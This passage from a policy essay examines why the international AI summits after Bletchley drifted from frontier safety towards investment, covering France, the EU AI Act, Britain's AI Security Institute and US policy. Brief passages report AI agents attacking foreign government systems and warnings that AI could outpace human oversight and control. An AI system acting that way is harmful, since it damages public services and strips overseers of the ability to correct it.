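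The same programme ran the New Delhi summit. In a background note, IndiaAI set out three principles ("People, Planet and Progress") and seven working groups, which it called chakras:

- Human capital: skills, and help for workers whose jobs change
- Inclusion: AI that works in more languages and cultures, and for people with disabilities
- Safe and trusted AI: tools for testing and overseeing AI systems
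- Resilience: AI that uses less energy
- Science: wider access to AI for researchers
- Democratising AI resources: access to data, computing power and models
- Social good: successful public uses of AI that other countries can copy

The organisers treated even safety largely as a problem of access to tools. According to the note, many countries in the Global South lack the tools to oversee AI, such as software for auditing algorithms, detecting bias or testing a model before its release. The working group was meant to spread those tools instead of "relying solely on regulatory instruments that may stifle innovation". A government without a testing laboratory might find this more useful than a discussion of models that only a handful of companies can build. But the subject had changed since Bletchley, where governments discussed how dangerous those models could become.

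Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission and one of the summit's lead organisers, described three goals in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*: to discuss how AI could empower people and promote innovation; to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms; and "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world". Few hosts have stated their commercial interest so openly. Singh said that the risks of frontier models remained "on the table", but that "conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that over the previous two years "the worst has not come true".

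### Why did the guests go along?

A host can choose a summit's name and tracks, but other governments decide whether to sign its text. Almost all the Bletchley signatories endorsed the New Delhi text, including Britain, which had started the series. If they still cared about frontier risk, they could have insisted on a sentence about it or refused to sign, and India's priorities don't explain why they did neither.

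The usual reply is that governments gave up almost nothing by signing a non-binding text, since they could endorse it and continue testing frontier models at home. Refusing to sign would have meant a quarrel with the host over a text that few voters would ever read.

The fate of the French proposals supports this reply, because France changed the subject of the summit but could not get its guests to accept an expensive obligation. The commission's World AI Organization would have set binding standards for AI systems under a treaty, with half its seats going to companies, researchers and other groups outside government. The Paris summit did not create it. The commission also proposed an international fund for public interest AI, with about €500 million a year. Current AI, the public interest platform launched in Paris with $400 million, was similar, but joining was optional for governments.

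Signing even a non-binding text still matters to some governments. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris Statement, although this publicly embarrassed the host. And if signing requires little commitment, that was also true in 2023. Some of the governments that endorsed the language of catastrophic harm at Bletchley may have done so mainly because Britain had drafted it and invited them.

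A more serious difficulty is that hosts with different interests should pull the agenda in different directions, yet the leaders' texts moved away from frontier risk at each of the three summits after Bletchley. The hosts' interests may have been similar, since countries that volunteer to host tend to have ambitions in AI but trail the United States and China. They therefore gain more from talking about access and investment than about restraining the countries ahead of them. But this does not explain why Britain, which was in much the same position in 2023, chose to focus on safety.

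The organisers denied having caused the change. "We didn't make that change in the global discourse," Bouverot said before the Paris summit, and Singh similarly remarked that conversations had moved on. Both had an obvious reason to present their own choices as the general mood. But Pouget, who had no such reason, also thought that many countries worried most about missing out on AI's opportunities. If he was right, many of the guests preferred the new agenda, and South Korea, France and India were responding to a demand that Britain had overlooked.

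The next two summits, hosted by Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, will test this explanation. If the host's priorities determine a summit's focus, either country could bring frontier safety back simply because it wants to be known for it.

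## The explanation from European fear of falling behind

European governments wanted a new agenda because they came to see economic decline and dependence on American technology as more immediate dangers than frontier AI. On this view, they used the Paris summit to attract capital and to signal to companies that Europe would regulate more lightly, and a summit about catastrophic risk would have served neither purpose.

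Someone can hold this view and still take frontier risk seriously. If Europe relies on foreign companies for its AI, it has little say over how they build it, so strengthening European companies could reasonably come first.

### France and the AI Act

France's concern predated the summits. In June 2023, five months before Bletchley, Macron told a technology fair in Paris that "we're going to invest like crazy" in AI, as Vanham (2023) reported in Fortune. Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral AI, was among the entrepreneurs on stage with him. The company was four weeks old, had no product and had just raised $113 million.

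That autumn the EU was negotiating the final text of its AI Act. Many negotiators wanted duties on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. On 9 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit ended, a meeting on the Act broke down because several governments, led by France, Germany and Italy, opposed any such duties. According to *AI Act at risk* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the three had suddenly reversed their position under pressure from national AI companies, particularly Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha.

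In November 2023, Mensch and Macron both argued for regulating how AI is used. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2023) quoted on 16 November, Mensch argued that governments ban malware but don't regulate the programming languages people use to write it. The next day Macron told a start-up event that the new law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). By contrast, in the Bletchley declaration, which France had endorsed about two weeks earlier, governments singled out frontier models because of what the models might be able to do, whatever their intended use.

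In a joint paper, the three governments proposed an alternative, "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct that would bind the companies that signed them but carry no sanctions at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported that companies would publish technical information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies.

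They lost the main point, since the final Act has binding duties for general-purpose models and extra ones for models above a set threshold of computing power. Macron was still unhappy on 11 December, when he said in Toulouse that Europe might end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent" (Brussels Signal, *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says*, 2023). French Tech Journal reported that he called it "a strange week", in which Mistral had raised almost €400 million and Europe had agreed on its regulations.

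This episode is good evidence that France's leaders feared falling behind well before they hosted a summit. But the fear alone didn't change what France was willing to sign, which limits the explanation. France resisted binding rules on powerful models at home while endorsing strong language about those models abroad, first at Bletchley and again in the ministers' statement at Seoul. The fear began to affect the summits when France could set the agenda.

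### The Draghi report

In September 2024 the fear acquired an official diagnosis. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, presented *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report he had written for the European Commission. Its main figures on growth and technology were these:

- Labour productivity in the EU had reached 95 percent of the American level in 1995, but had since fallen below 80 percent.
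- American developers had produced about 70 percent of foundation models since 2017.
- Companies in the United States received 61 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, and companies in the EU 6 percent.
- To meet its existing goals, the EU needed at least €750–800 billion of additional investment each year, or 4.4–4.7 percent of its GDP.

The last figure covers decarbonisation, defence and digital technology in general, so it is not an estimate of what Europe should spend on AI.

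Draghi attributed most of the growing productivity gap to the technology sector. He found that, excluding that sector, European productivity had grown about as fast as American productivity over the previous twenty years. He called the need for faster growth "an existential challenge"; the Bletchley signatories had avoided the word "existential" when describing AI. Draghi argued that the EU would lose its reason for being if Europe could no longer pay for its defence, its welfare states and its climate goals.

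Draghi blamed regulation for part of the problem, counting about 100 EU laws focused on technology. One of his examples was the AI Act's computing threshold, which he said some leading models already exceeded. But he gave at least as much attention to fragmented markets, scarce capital and expensive energy. He told the European Parliament that removing obstacles for start-ups was "not about deregulation", and called for a shift "from trying to restrain this technology to understanding how to benefit from it" (Draghi, 2024, *Address by Mr. Draghi*).

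That sentence would have suited the Paris summit, but the French plan came before Draghi's report. The French AI commission published its proposals in March 2024, and Bouverot explained the change of theme in July. Draghi did influence the European Commission. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, included many of his recommendations in her instructions to new commissioners, and in January 2025 the Commission based a five-year economic plan on his analysis, according to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*. By the time of the summit, the Commission had largely adopted the view that France had argued for in 2023.

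### What was in the Paris billions?

The French government was looking for investors, and CSIS noted that its long invitation list helped France attract interest in its AI sector, though it made consensus much harder. Many of the companies that had written the safety frameworks promised at Seoul came to Paris, but they used the summit stage to talk about innovation and show new products, and none presented its framework there.

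On 10 February 2025, Macron told investors, "You have to choose Europe and France for AI" (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, official transcript). He announced €109 billion of investment in France and said that, relative to the size of the two markets, this matched recent American announcements, presumably including the Stargate data-centre project. He also promised quick permits and pointed to France's surplus of low-carbon nuclear electricity.

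The €109 billion was all private money from French and foreign investors, as Macron said. Stargardter of Reuters listed some of the pledges, which varied a good deal in how firm and how new they were.

| Investor | Amount | Status in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to €50 billion | Possible total over the coming years |
| Brookfield, Canada | €20 billion | Planned |
| Fluidstack | €10 billion | First phase of a supercomputer, under a memorandum of understanding |
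| Digital Realty | Up to €6 billion | Planned data centres |
| Apollo | $5 billion | Initial funding for energy projects related to AI |
| Amazon | Over €1.2 billion | Already pledged in May 2024 |
| Equinix | €630 million | Part of a €750 million pledge |

The first two investors account for almost two thirds of the total if the Emirati money reaches its upper limit. Amazon had made its pledge nine months earlier, at a different French investment summit.

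The next day von der Leyen launched InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI in Europe. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and von der Leyen said the EU could "top up" this amount by €50 billion (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*).

The private share came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group led by the American investment firm General Catalyst that includes Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral. Fortune (2025) reported that international investors had "earmarked" the money for opportunities in Europe over five years. When a journalist later asked for details, a spokeswoman said only that investors "stand ready to activate" the money, according to Communications of the ACM's *Can EU's €200B 'InvestAI' Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*.

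DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) describes the other €50 billion as public funding, but little of it was clearly new. The €50 billion included a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) explains that the Commission's first contribution would come from existing programmes, such as the research fund Horizon Europe, and that member states could add money from their existing EU regional funds. Von der Leyen also cited €10 billion of public investment in smaller "AI factories", but the Commission and member states had committed that money before the summit.

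The two headline sums, totaling €309 billion, were mostly money that private investors said they intended to spend. They may also overlap, since Mistral and other companies took part in both efforts. Neither Macron nor von der Leyen gave a figure for new public money. Even if investors spend the full €200 billion of InvestAI, it would cover only about three months of the additional investment that Draghi thought Europe needed every year.

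The sources of the money also complicate the claim that Europe feared dependence, because much of the capital was American, Canadian or Emirati. Macron urged European companies to "buy European", yet he welcomed American investors and wanted new partnerships with American and Asian chipmakers. He seems to have cared more about having the data centres in France than about who owned them.

### Which rules did the EU relax?

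Investors in Paris also heard promises of lighter regulation. Macron said Europe had to "synchronize with the rest of the world", which DFRLab took as a sign that competition had replaced safety as the main concern. In the transcript, he is talking about how long permits and authorisations take, including for clinical trials, so the remark is weak evidence about rules for frontier models. The Commission was more specific. According to Eunews' *Von der Leyen's European way to artificial intelligence* (2025), it promised a "very innovation-friendly" application of the AI Act through coming "omnibus" laws, which amend several existing laws at once.

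Von der Leyen promised to cut red tape too, but in the same speech she defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones. She also called the event "the third Summit on AI safety", a description its French hosts had avoided for a year.

The AI liability directive was the first law to be dropped. The Commission had proposed it in 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation in court. On 21 January 2025 Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, published a timetable for adopting it by February 2026, and a consultation opened on 3 February. On 11 February, the last day of the summit, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives this sequence. *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents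 proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission confirmed its decision in July despite resistance from some lawmakers and governments. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

The AI liability directive was already in difficulty before the Commission withdrew it. A European Parliament committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*, and Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) judged that its prospects had been poor before the summit. The timing still looks suspicious. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, linked the withdrawal to the American vice-president's speech in Paris the same day, and reported that the Commission added the directive to its list of withdrawals only in the final version of its work programme. The decision is consistent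 with a wish to reassure investors, but it could probably have happened without one. The directive also concerned compensation after harm, and no part of it dealt specifically with frontier models.

The larger change came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, so it did not only loosen regulation.

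The EU delayed many of its rules on uses of AI but kept its rules for the most powerful models. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for those models on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus took effect. Macron had asked for nearly the reverse in 2023, when he wanted Europe to regulate uses and leave the technology alone.

Competitiveness itself is a likely reason. The duties on high-risk uses apply to a great many European businesses, while the rules for the most powerful models apply to a few developers, most of them American. In 2024 American institutions produced 40 notable AI models and European ones produced three, according to Stanford University figures cited in Communications of the ACM. A government worried about its own industry therefore gains less by relaxing the rules for frontier models, although Mistral would benefit.

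The fear of falling behind thus had much more effect on what European leaders said in Paris than on European frontier-safety law. Europe's legislation shows that it had not lost interest in severe risks from AI, although the Paris Statement alone would suggest that it had.

### Investment pledges in New Delhi

The motive behind the French announcements also explains part of the Indian summit. Besides the infrastructure pledges of more than $250 billion, Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and other advanced technology within two years, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The two totals probably overlap.

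These sums are also hard to compare because they cover different periods and regions. The conglomerate Reliance and its telecoms business pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani, another conglomerate, pledged $100 billion by 2035. Together they exceed Vaishnaw's $200 billion, but over a much longer period. If both companies spent at an even pace, they would invest only about $50 billion in the first two years. Microsoft's $50 billion by 2030 was for the whole Global South, and the company had committed $17.5 billion to India the year before.

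Like France, India wanted data centres at home, but it did not quite share France's fear. Its largest pledges came from Indian companies, and during the summit the government joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. In New Delhi, anxiety about American technology was most noticeable among Europeans. Mensch argued there that every government and hospital using AI needs control of "the turn-on and turn-off button", in case a foreign supplier withdraws access. By then, President Trump's efforts to acquire Greenland had made that seem more likely to Europeans.

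A simpler explanation for the pledges is that any host can announce an investment with only a willing company, whereas a declaration needs the consent of every government that signs it. Investment announcements also give the host a large number to report at the end. France's €109 billion gave India a figure to beat. Some policymakers in New Delhi described India's summit to Nolan as a natural progression from Paris, where the shift from governance to commerce had begun. CEPA expects countries that can offer computing power, training and finance to shape the agenda of later summits too.

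Yet a host can attract investors and still talk about danger. Sunak courted technology companies in 2023 with a promise to lead on AI safety. Competition for capital explains why data centres took up so much of the programme in Paris and New Delhi, but the hosts would have lost few, if any, of these investments by including a sentence about catastrophic risk in either declaration.

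## The explanation from British politics

Britain started the series to discuss frontier safety, so it was well placed to object when later hosts changed the subject. According to this explanation, it largely failed to object because its government changed. Labour won the general election of July 2024, six weeks after the Seoul summit, and made economic growth its first priority. The series lost its sponsor, and France and India could drop frontier risk without overruling anyone strongly committed to it.

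Britain's focus on AI safety had depended heavily on Rishi Sunak. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, an official letter about his later work for Anthropic, calls him "the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit". His successor had less reason to spend effort on the subject.

Sunak was still prime minister when the Seoul leaders added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and the French commission had published its plans two months earlier, so the election could not have caused either step. At most, it explains why nobody pushed back afterwards.

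### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a pledge Ritchie reminded the party of two years later in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Sunak's government had said only that it might consider binding measures for such developers in certain circumstances, and it had no short-term plans for any, according to *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. Anyone comparing the two parties in mid-2024 would have expected Britain to press harder for frontier safety under Labour.

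The law never came. Newspapers had predicted an AI bill in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans. Bird & Bird noted that the government proposed binding measures but named no bill. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 covered cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition, but again included no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

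In the same month, a member of Parliament asked whether voluntary commitments were enough when scientists were warning of existential risks. The minister replied that regulations already applied to AI "at the point of use" and that the government had taken new powers over chatbots, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Macron had argued much the same in 2023.

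Ritchie thought the delay had become harder to defend. In 2024 the case for a law had rested largely on capabilities that AI might develop in the future. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and Ritchie argued that such capabilities now existed.

Labour's growth policy moved much faster. Within weeks of the election Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, commissioned a plan from the investor Matt Clifford, and the government published it in January 2025 as the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Most of its fifty recommendations were about building data centres, expanding computing power and using AI in public services. Clifford had represented Sunak in the preparations for Bletchley, and he also recommended that the government keep supporting the AI Safety Institute. The arrival of people who had never taken frontier risk seriously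 therefore can't explain the change of emphasis.

### The refusal to sign in Paris

Four weeks after the plan came out, Britain refused to sign the Paris Statement. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement, but it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The government denied that it was following the United States.

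Taken at face value, these reasons count against the idea that Britain had lost interest, because a government that finds a text too weak on national security wants it to say more about danger. The complaint was also fair, since the Paris Statement did not cover severe risks.

But a year later, under the same prime minister, Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is no clearer about governance and hardly stronger on security. If these shortcomings justified a refusal in February 2025, they should have justified one in February 2026.

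Britain may have decided that a second refusal would achieve nothing. The American position may also have mattered more than the government admitted, since Britain and the United States refused to sign at the same summit and both signed at the other three. This is only suggestive, because most participants signed at those three. Britain's refusal did nothing for frontier safety, because 58 countries endorsed the text anyway.

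### What changed with the institute's name

Kyle announced the AI Safety Institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. The institute gained a stronger mandate on crime and national security, including a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

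When it was founded, the institute had a very broad remit, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In their foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The 2025 change removed some of the less extreme harms from the remit and kept the gravest. In a letter to Parliament that year, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people.

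The renaming is therefore weaker evidence of a retreat from frontier safety than it looks, because the AI Security Institute kept studying severe harm from frontier models. It also worked on topics beyond security in the narrow sense, and lists among its recent work a large study of how AI models persuade people, published in *Science*.

Still, other governments learned something about British priorities from the name. A year later, the New Delhi Declaration also replaced "safe" with "secure" and kept far less of the substance.

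### Did Britain lead by testing instead?

A more favourable reading is that Britain continued to lead through its AI Security Institute. Under Starmer it no longer set the agenda of a summit, but it kept funding the institute, one of the few public bodies able to examine the most advanced models. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to Starmer, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

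The institute's work on Mythos is the best evidence for this reading. In April 2026 the institute showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, by then the technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. She planned to cooperate on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Cavanaugh and Singer wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026) that the institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to the Mythos models.

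Ministers used such findings mainly to warn people in Britain. In *AI cyber threats* (2026), Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses that only a few experts could find before.

The institute also measured how quickly dangerous skills spread. It found that leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Restricting a dangerous model may therefore delay the spread of its skills by only about half a year, which is a good reason to want an international agreement in addition to the institute.

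By October 2026 the institute had over a hundred technical experts, the minister for AI said in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Its budget is harder to isolate. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) cites £500 million from the latest Budget, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review, but the £500 million also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

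More public money was available for building AI. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government was investing £1.6 billion in Britain's own AI capabilities: £500 million for companies and £1.1 billion for hardware.

The main weakness of leading by testing is that Britain has no legal right to see a model before its release. The minister in the Lords had boasted of early access to Mythos and its successor, Fable. By September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

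The obstacle seems to have been in Washington, which meant that Britain's leadership in testing depended on diplomacy. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and had then dropped the request. The next day the British government confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, following work with the developers and the American government.

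In its report of 18 November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose eleven members come from three parties, called the institute's work "invaluable" but stressed that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will hand over models or disclose incidents. It also does not settle what happens if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

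The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment. The first gap was that Britain had not defined acceptable harm or set risk thresholds. Ministers had promised to work on such thresholds at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, but thirty months later Britain still had none. More testing could not have filled this gap, because tests measure what a model can do and the government would still have to decide how much danger to accept.

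### Burnham's partial return to frontier safety

Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026 and showed little sign of reviving the subject. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was "not a priority" for him. Burnham then abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and an enlarged business department took over much of its work. This looked like a demotion for AI, although he also gave Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, a seat at the cabinet table.

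By 22 September Burnham was planning to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the meantime, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone within the decade. Reports of AI agents from American companies attacking government systems abroad had also been growing, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

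Narayan still saw no need for a new law and would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the infrastructure and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. A lawyer cited by Breese thought this overstated the legal position. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without a licence, but a developer with licences can train lawfully.

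The measures the government announced on 12 October were mostly about defence. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised wider use of AI to find flaws in government systems, after two pilots helped find and fix more than a thousand. Officials would also plan for serious incidents involving AI agents and look at how operators should report near misses.

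Under one item that went further, the government would explore changes to its cybersecurity bill and related rules to protect essential services from loss of control over AI systems. The organisers in Paris had left this danger off their agenda twenty months earlier. Narayan also asked developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, as sixteen companies had promised at Seoul, but he still did not require it.

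The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, warned that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work for much more capable systems (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

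They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun. If they are right, a government that waits for proof will probably act too late.

Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He proposed four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
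- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Three years after Bletchley, loss of human control was again central to a British prime minister's diplomacy. But the principles contain no threshold at which a developer would have to stop, so in that respect they are weaker than the companies' promises at Seoul.

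Domestic results were even weaker. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wanted an international agreement before any dedicated British law. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing of frontier models, arguing that a law in Britain alone could cut the country off from technology developed elsewhere. The government had still not fulfilled the 2024 manifesto promise.

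Burnham also chose a different venue, the G20, whose leaders will meet under his chairmanship in November 2027, five months after the next AI summit in Geneva. The G20 is smaller than the group that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but agreement will not be easy. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Krasodomski argued that Britain needed the support of both the United States and China.

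### Party, prime minister or events?

Three prime ministers in just over three years offer a rough test of what drove British policy.

| | Sunak, to July 2024 | Starmer, July 2024 to July 2026 | Burnham, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Conservative | Labour | Labour |
| Diplomacy on frontier safety | Founded the summits | Refused to sign in Paris, signed in New Delhi | Seeks a G20 agreement |
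| Binding rules for frontier developers | No short-term plans | Promised, not introduced | International agreement first |
| Main international meeting chaired by Britain | AI summits of 2023 and 2024 | None on AI | G20 in 2027 |

Which party was in power explains the least. Labour governed both when Britain neglected diplomacy on frontier AI and when Britain resumed it, and Labour had promised stricter rules than the Conservatives. None of the three governments passed a law on frontier models.

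Who is prime minister clearly matters, because Sunak took up the subject personally and Starmer did not. But Burnham's convictions do not explain his change of course well, since he began with little interest in AI. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he told the committee he had started to hear comments "from various quarters" that pointed to a change in Britain's posture. He credited the institute, the AI companies and other leaders, and praised Sunak for setting up the institute.

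Events fit Burnham's case best. He said that more AI-assisted cyberattacks were reported to the authorities in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, and that one had probably just hit the ministry that pays benefits and pensions. He found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

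Alarm inside the companies may have mattered as much as the attacks. In 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that the pace of development surprised even them. Burnham spoke to two of these men two days before his announcement and planned to call the third.

Yet events alone did not lead Starmer's government to introduce a bill or try to put catastrophic risk back into an international declaration. The government knew in April 2026 what Mythos could do, and it responded with tests and warnings to businesses.

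Burnham had an opportunity that Starmer lacked, because Britain was about to take the chair of the G20. Britain campaigned for frontier safety under both Sunak and Burnham when it was preparing to host, but did much less as a guest in Paris and New Delhi. Its return to the subject partly supports the explanation that the summits followed their hosts' priorities. It also suggests that Britain might have stayed fairly quiet in Paris even if Sunak had won the election.

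## The explanation from Washington and DeepSeek in January 2025

On 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, two events made AI look much more like a race between the United States and China. Donald Trump returned to the presidency and began undoing his predecessor's AI policy. DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the industry, released a model that came close to the best American ones.

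According to this explanation, a government that thinks it is in a race will not discuss restraint. It could lose the lead by slowing down, and the danger would remain if its rival carried on. Almost all frontier models come from the United States and China, so the summits could achieve little on frontier safety without them.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI; DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
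| 21 January | Trump hosts the announcement of the Stargate data-centre project |
| 23 January | Trump signs a new order on American leadership in AI |
| 27 January | The chipmaker Nvidia loses almost $600 billion in market value |
| 30 January | Date on a leaked draft of the Paris Statement |
| 6 February | EU governments finish approving the Paris text |
| 10–11 February | Paris summit; Vice President JD Vance speaks on the second day |

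### Trump's reversal

Joe Biden had signed the revoked order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, and it contained the rule about foreign customers of computing power that had worried the French. Trump had been criticising Biden's "more careful and wary approach", as Shivaram (2025) put it in a radio report on the Paris summit.

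In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so DeepSeek did not prompt that decision. Trump's new order of 23 January set the goal of enhancing America's "global AI dominance" and required officials to write an action plan.

Stargate was a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX to spend up to $500 billion of private money on American data centres over four years. Its announcement probably affected the Paris summit more than the revoked order did, because Macron compared France's €109 billion with recent American plans. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* described early 2025 as the "starting gun for an international AI investment race". Stargate therefore helps explain the size of the sums in Paris, but France had settled the summit's programme long before the plan was announced.

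### Vance's argument

Vance set out the new American position in Paris on 11 February. According to the transcript in Vance's *Remarks* (2025), his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He made four main claims about safety and regulation:

- Excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
- The companies that ask most loudly for regulation are often those that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whom a safety rule would benefit.
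- Countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, and not by "hand-wringing about safety".
- Authoritarian governments had used AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and the United States would keep dangerous capabilities from them.

The claim about dominant companies is the strongest of these. A compulsory test costs a large developer little compared with its revenue, but it could keep a start-up out of the market. But a danger can be real even if some companies would profit from rules against it. Governments can also exempt small developers, as the EU did by applying its strictest duties only to models above a threshold of computing power.

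Vance accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous. He compared it to a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, saying such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". The comparison fits misuse but is a poor fit for loss of control, where the danger is that its operators can no longer direct the system. Near the end of his speech, he added that his approach did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window".

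Supporters thought Vance's speech had changed the debate. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution. A year later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, recalled that Vance had "sought to refocus the AI conversation" from safety to opportunity (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

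But the French hosts had already refocused the summit and largely abandoned the subject of "AI safety" by the time Vance attacked it. CSIS judged that the Trump administration agreed with Macron's shift towards opportunity, investment and limited regulation. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) likewise says Vance endorsed Macron's emphasis on opportunities. The administration and Macron disagreed mainly about European technology laws and international institutions.

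### The reported American conditions in Paris

According to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher writing for RUSI, The Times reported on the first day of the summit that the United States had set three conditions for the statement. It was not to mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations.

This evidence is second-hand, and the Americans did not confirm it at the time. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reported that the Americans gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign. A later article in The Times, *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, gave a somewhat different account, in which Washington had pushed to remove language such as "inclusive" and "sustainable". CSIS reported objections to multilateralism, diversity and environmental references.

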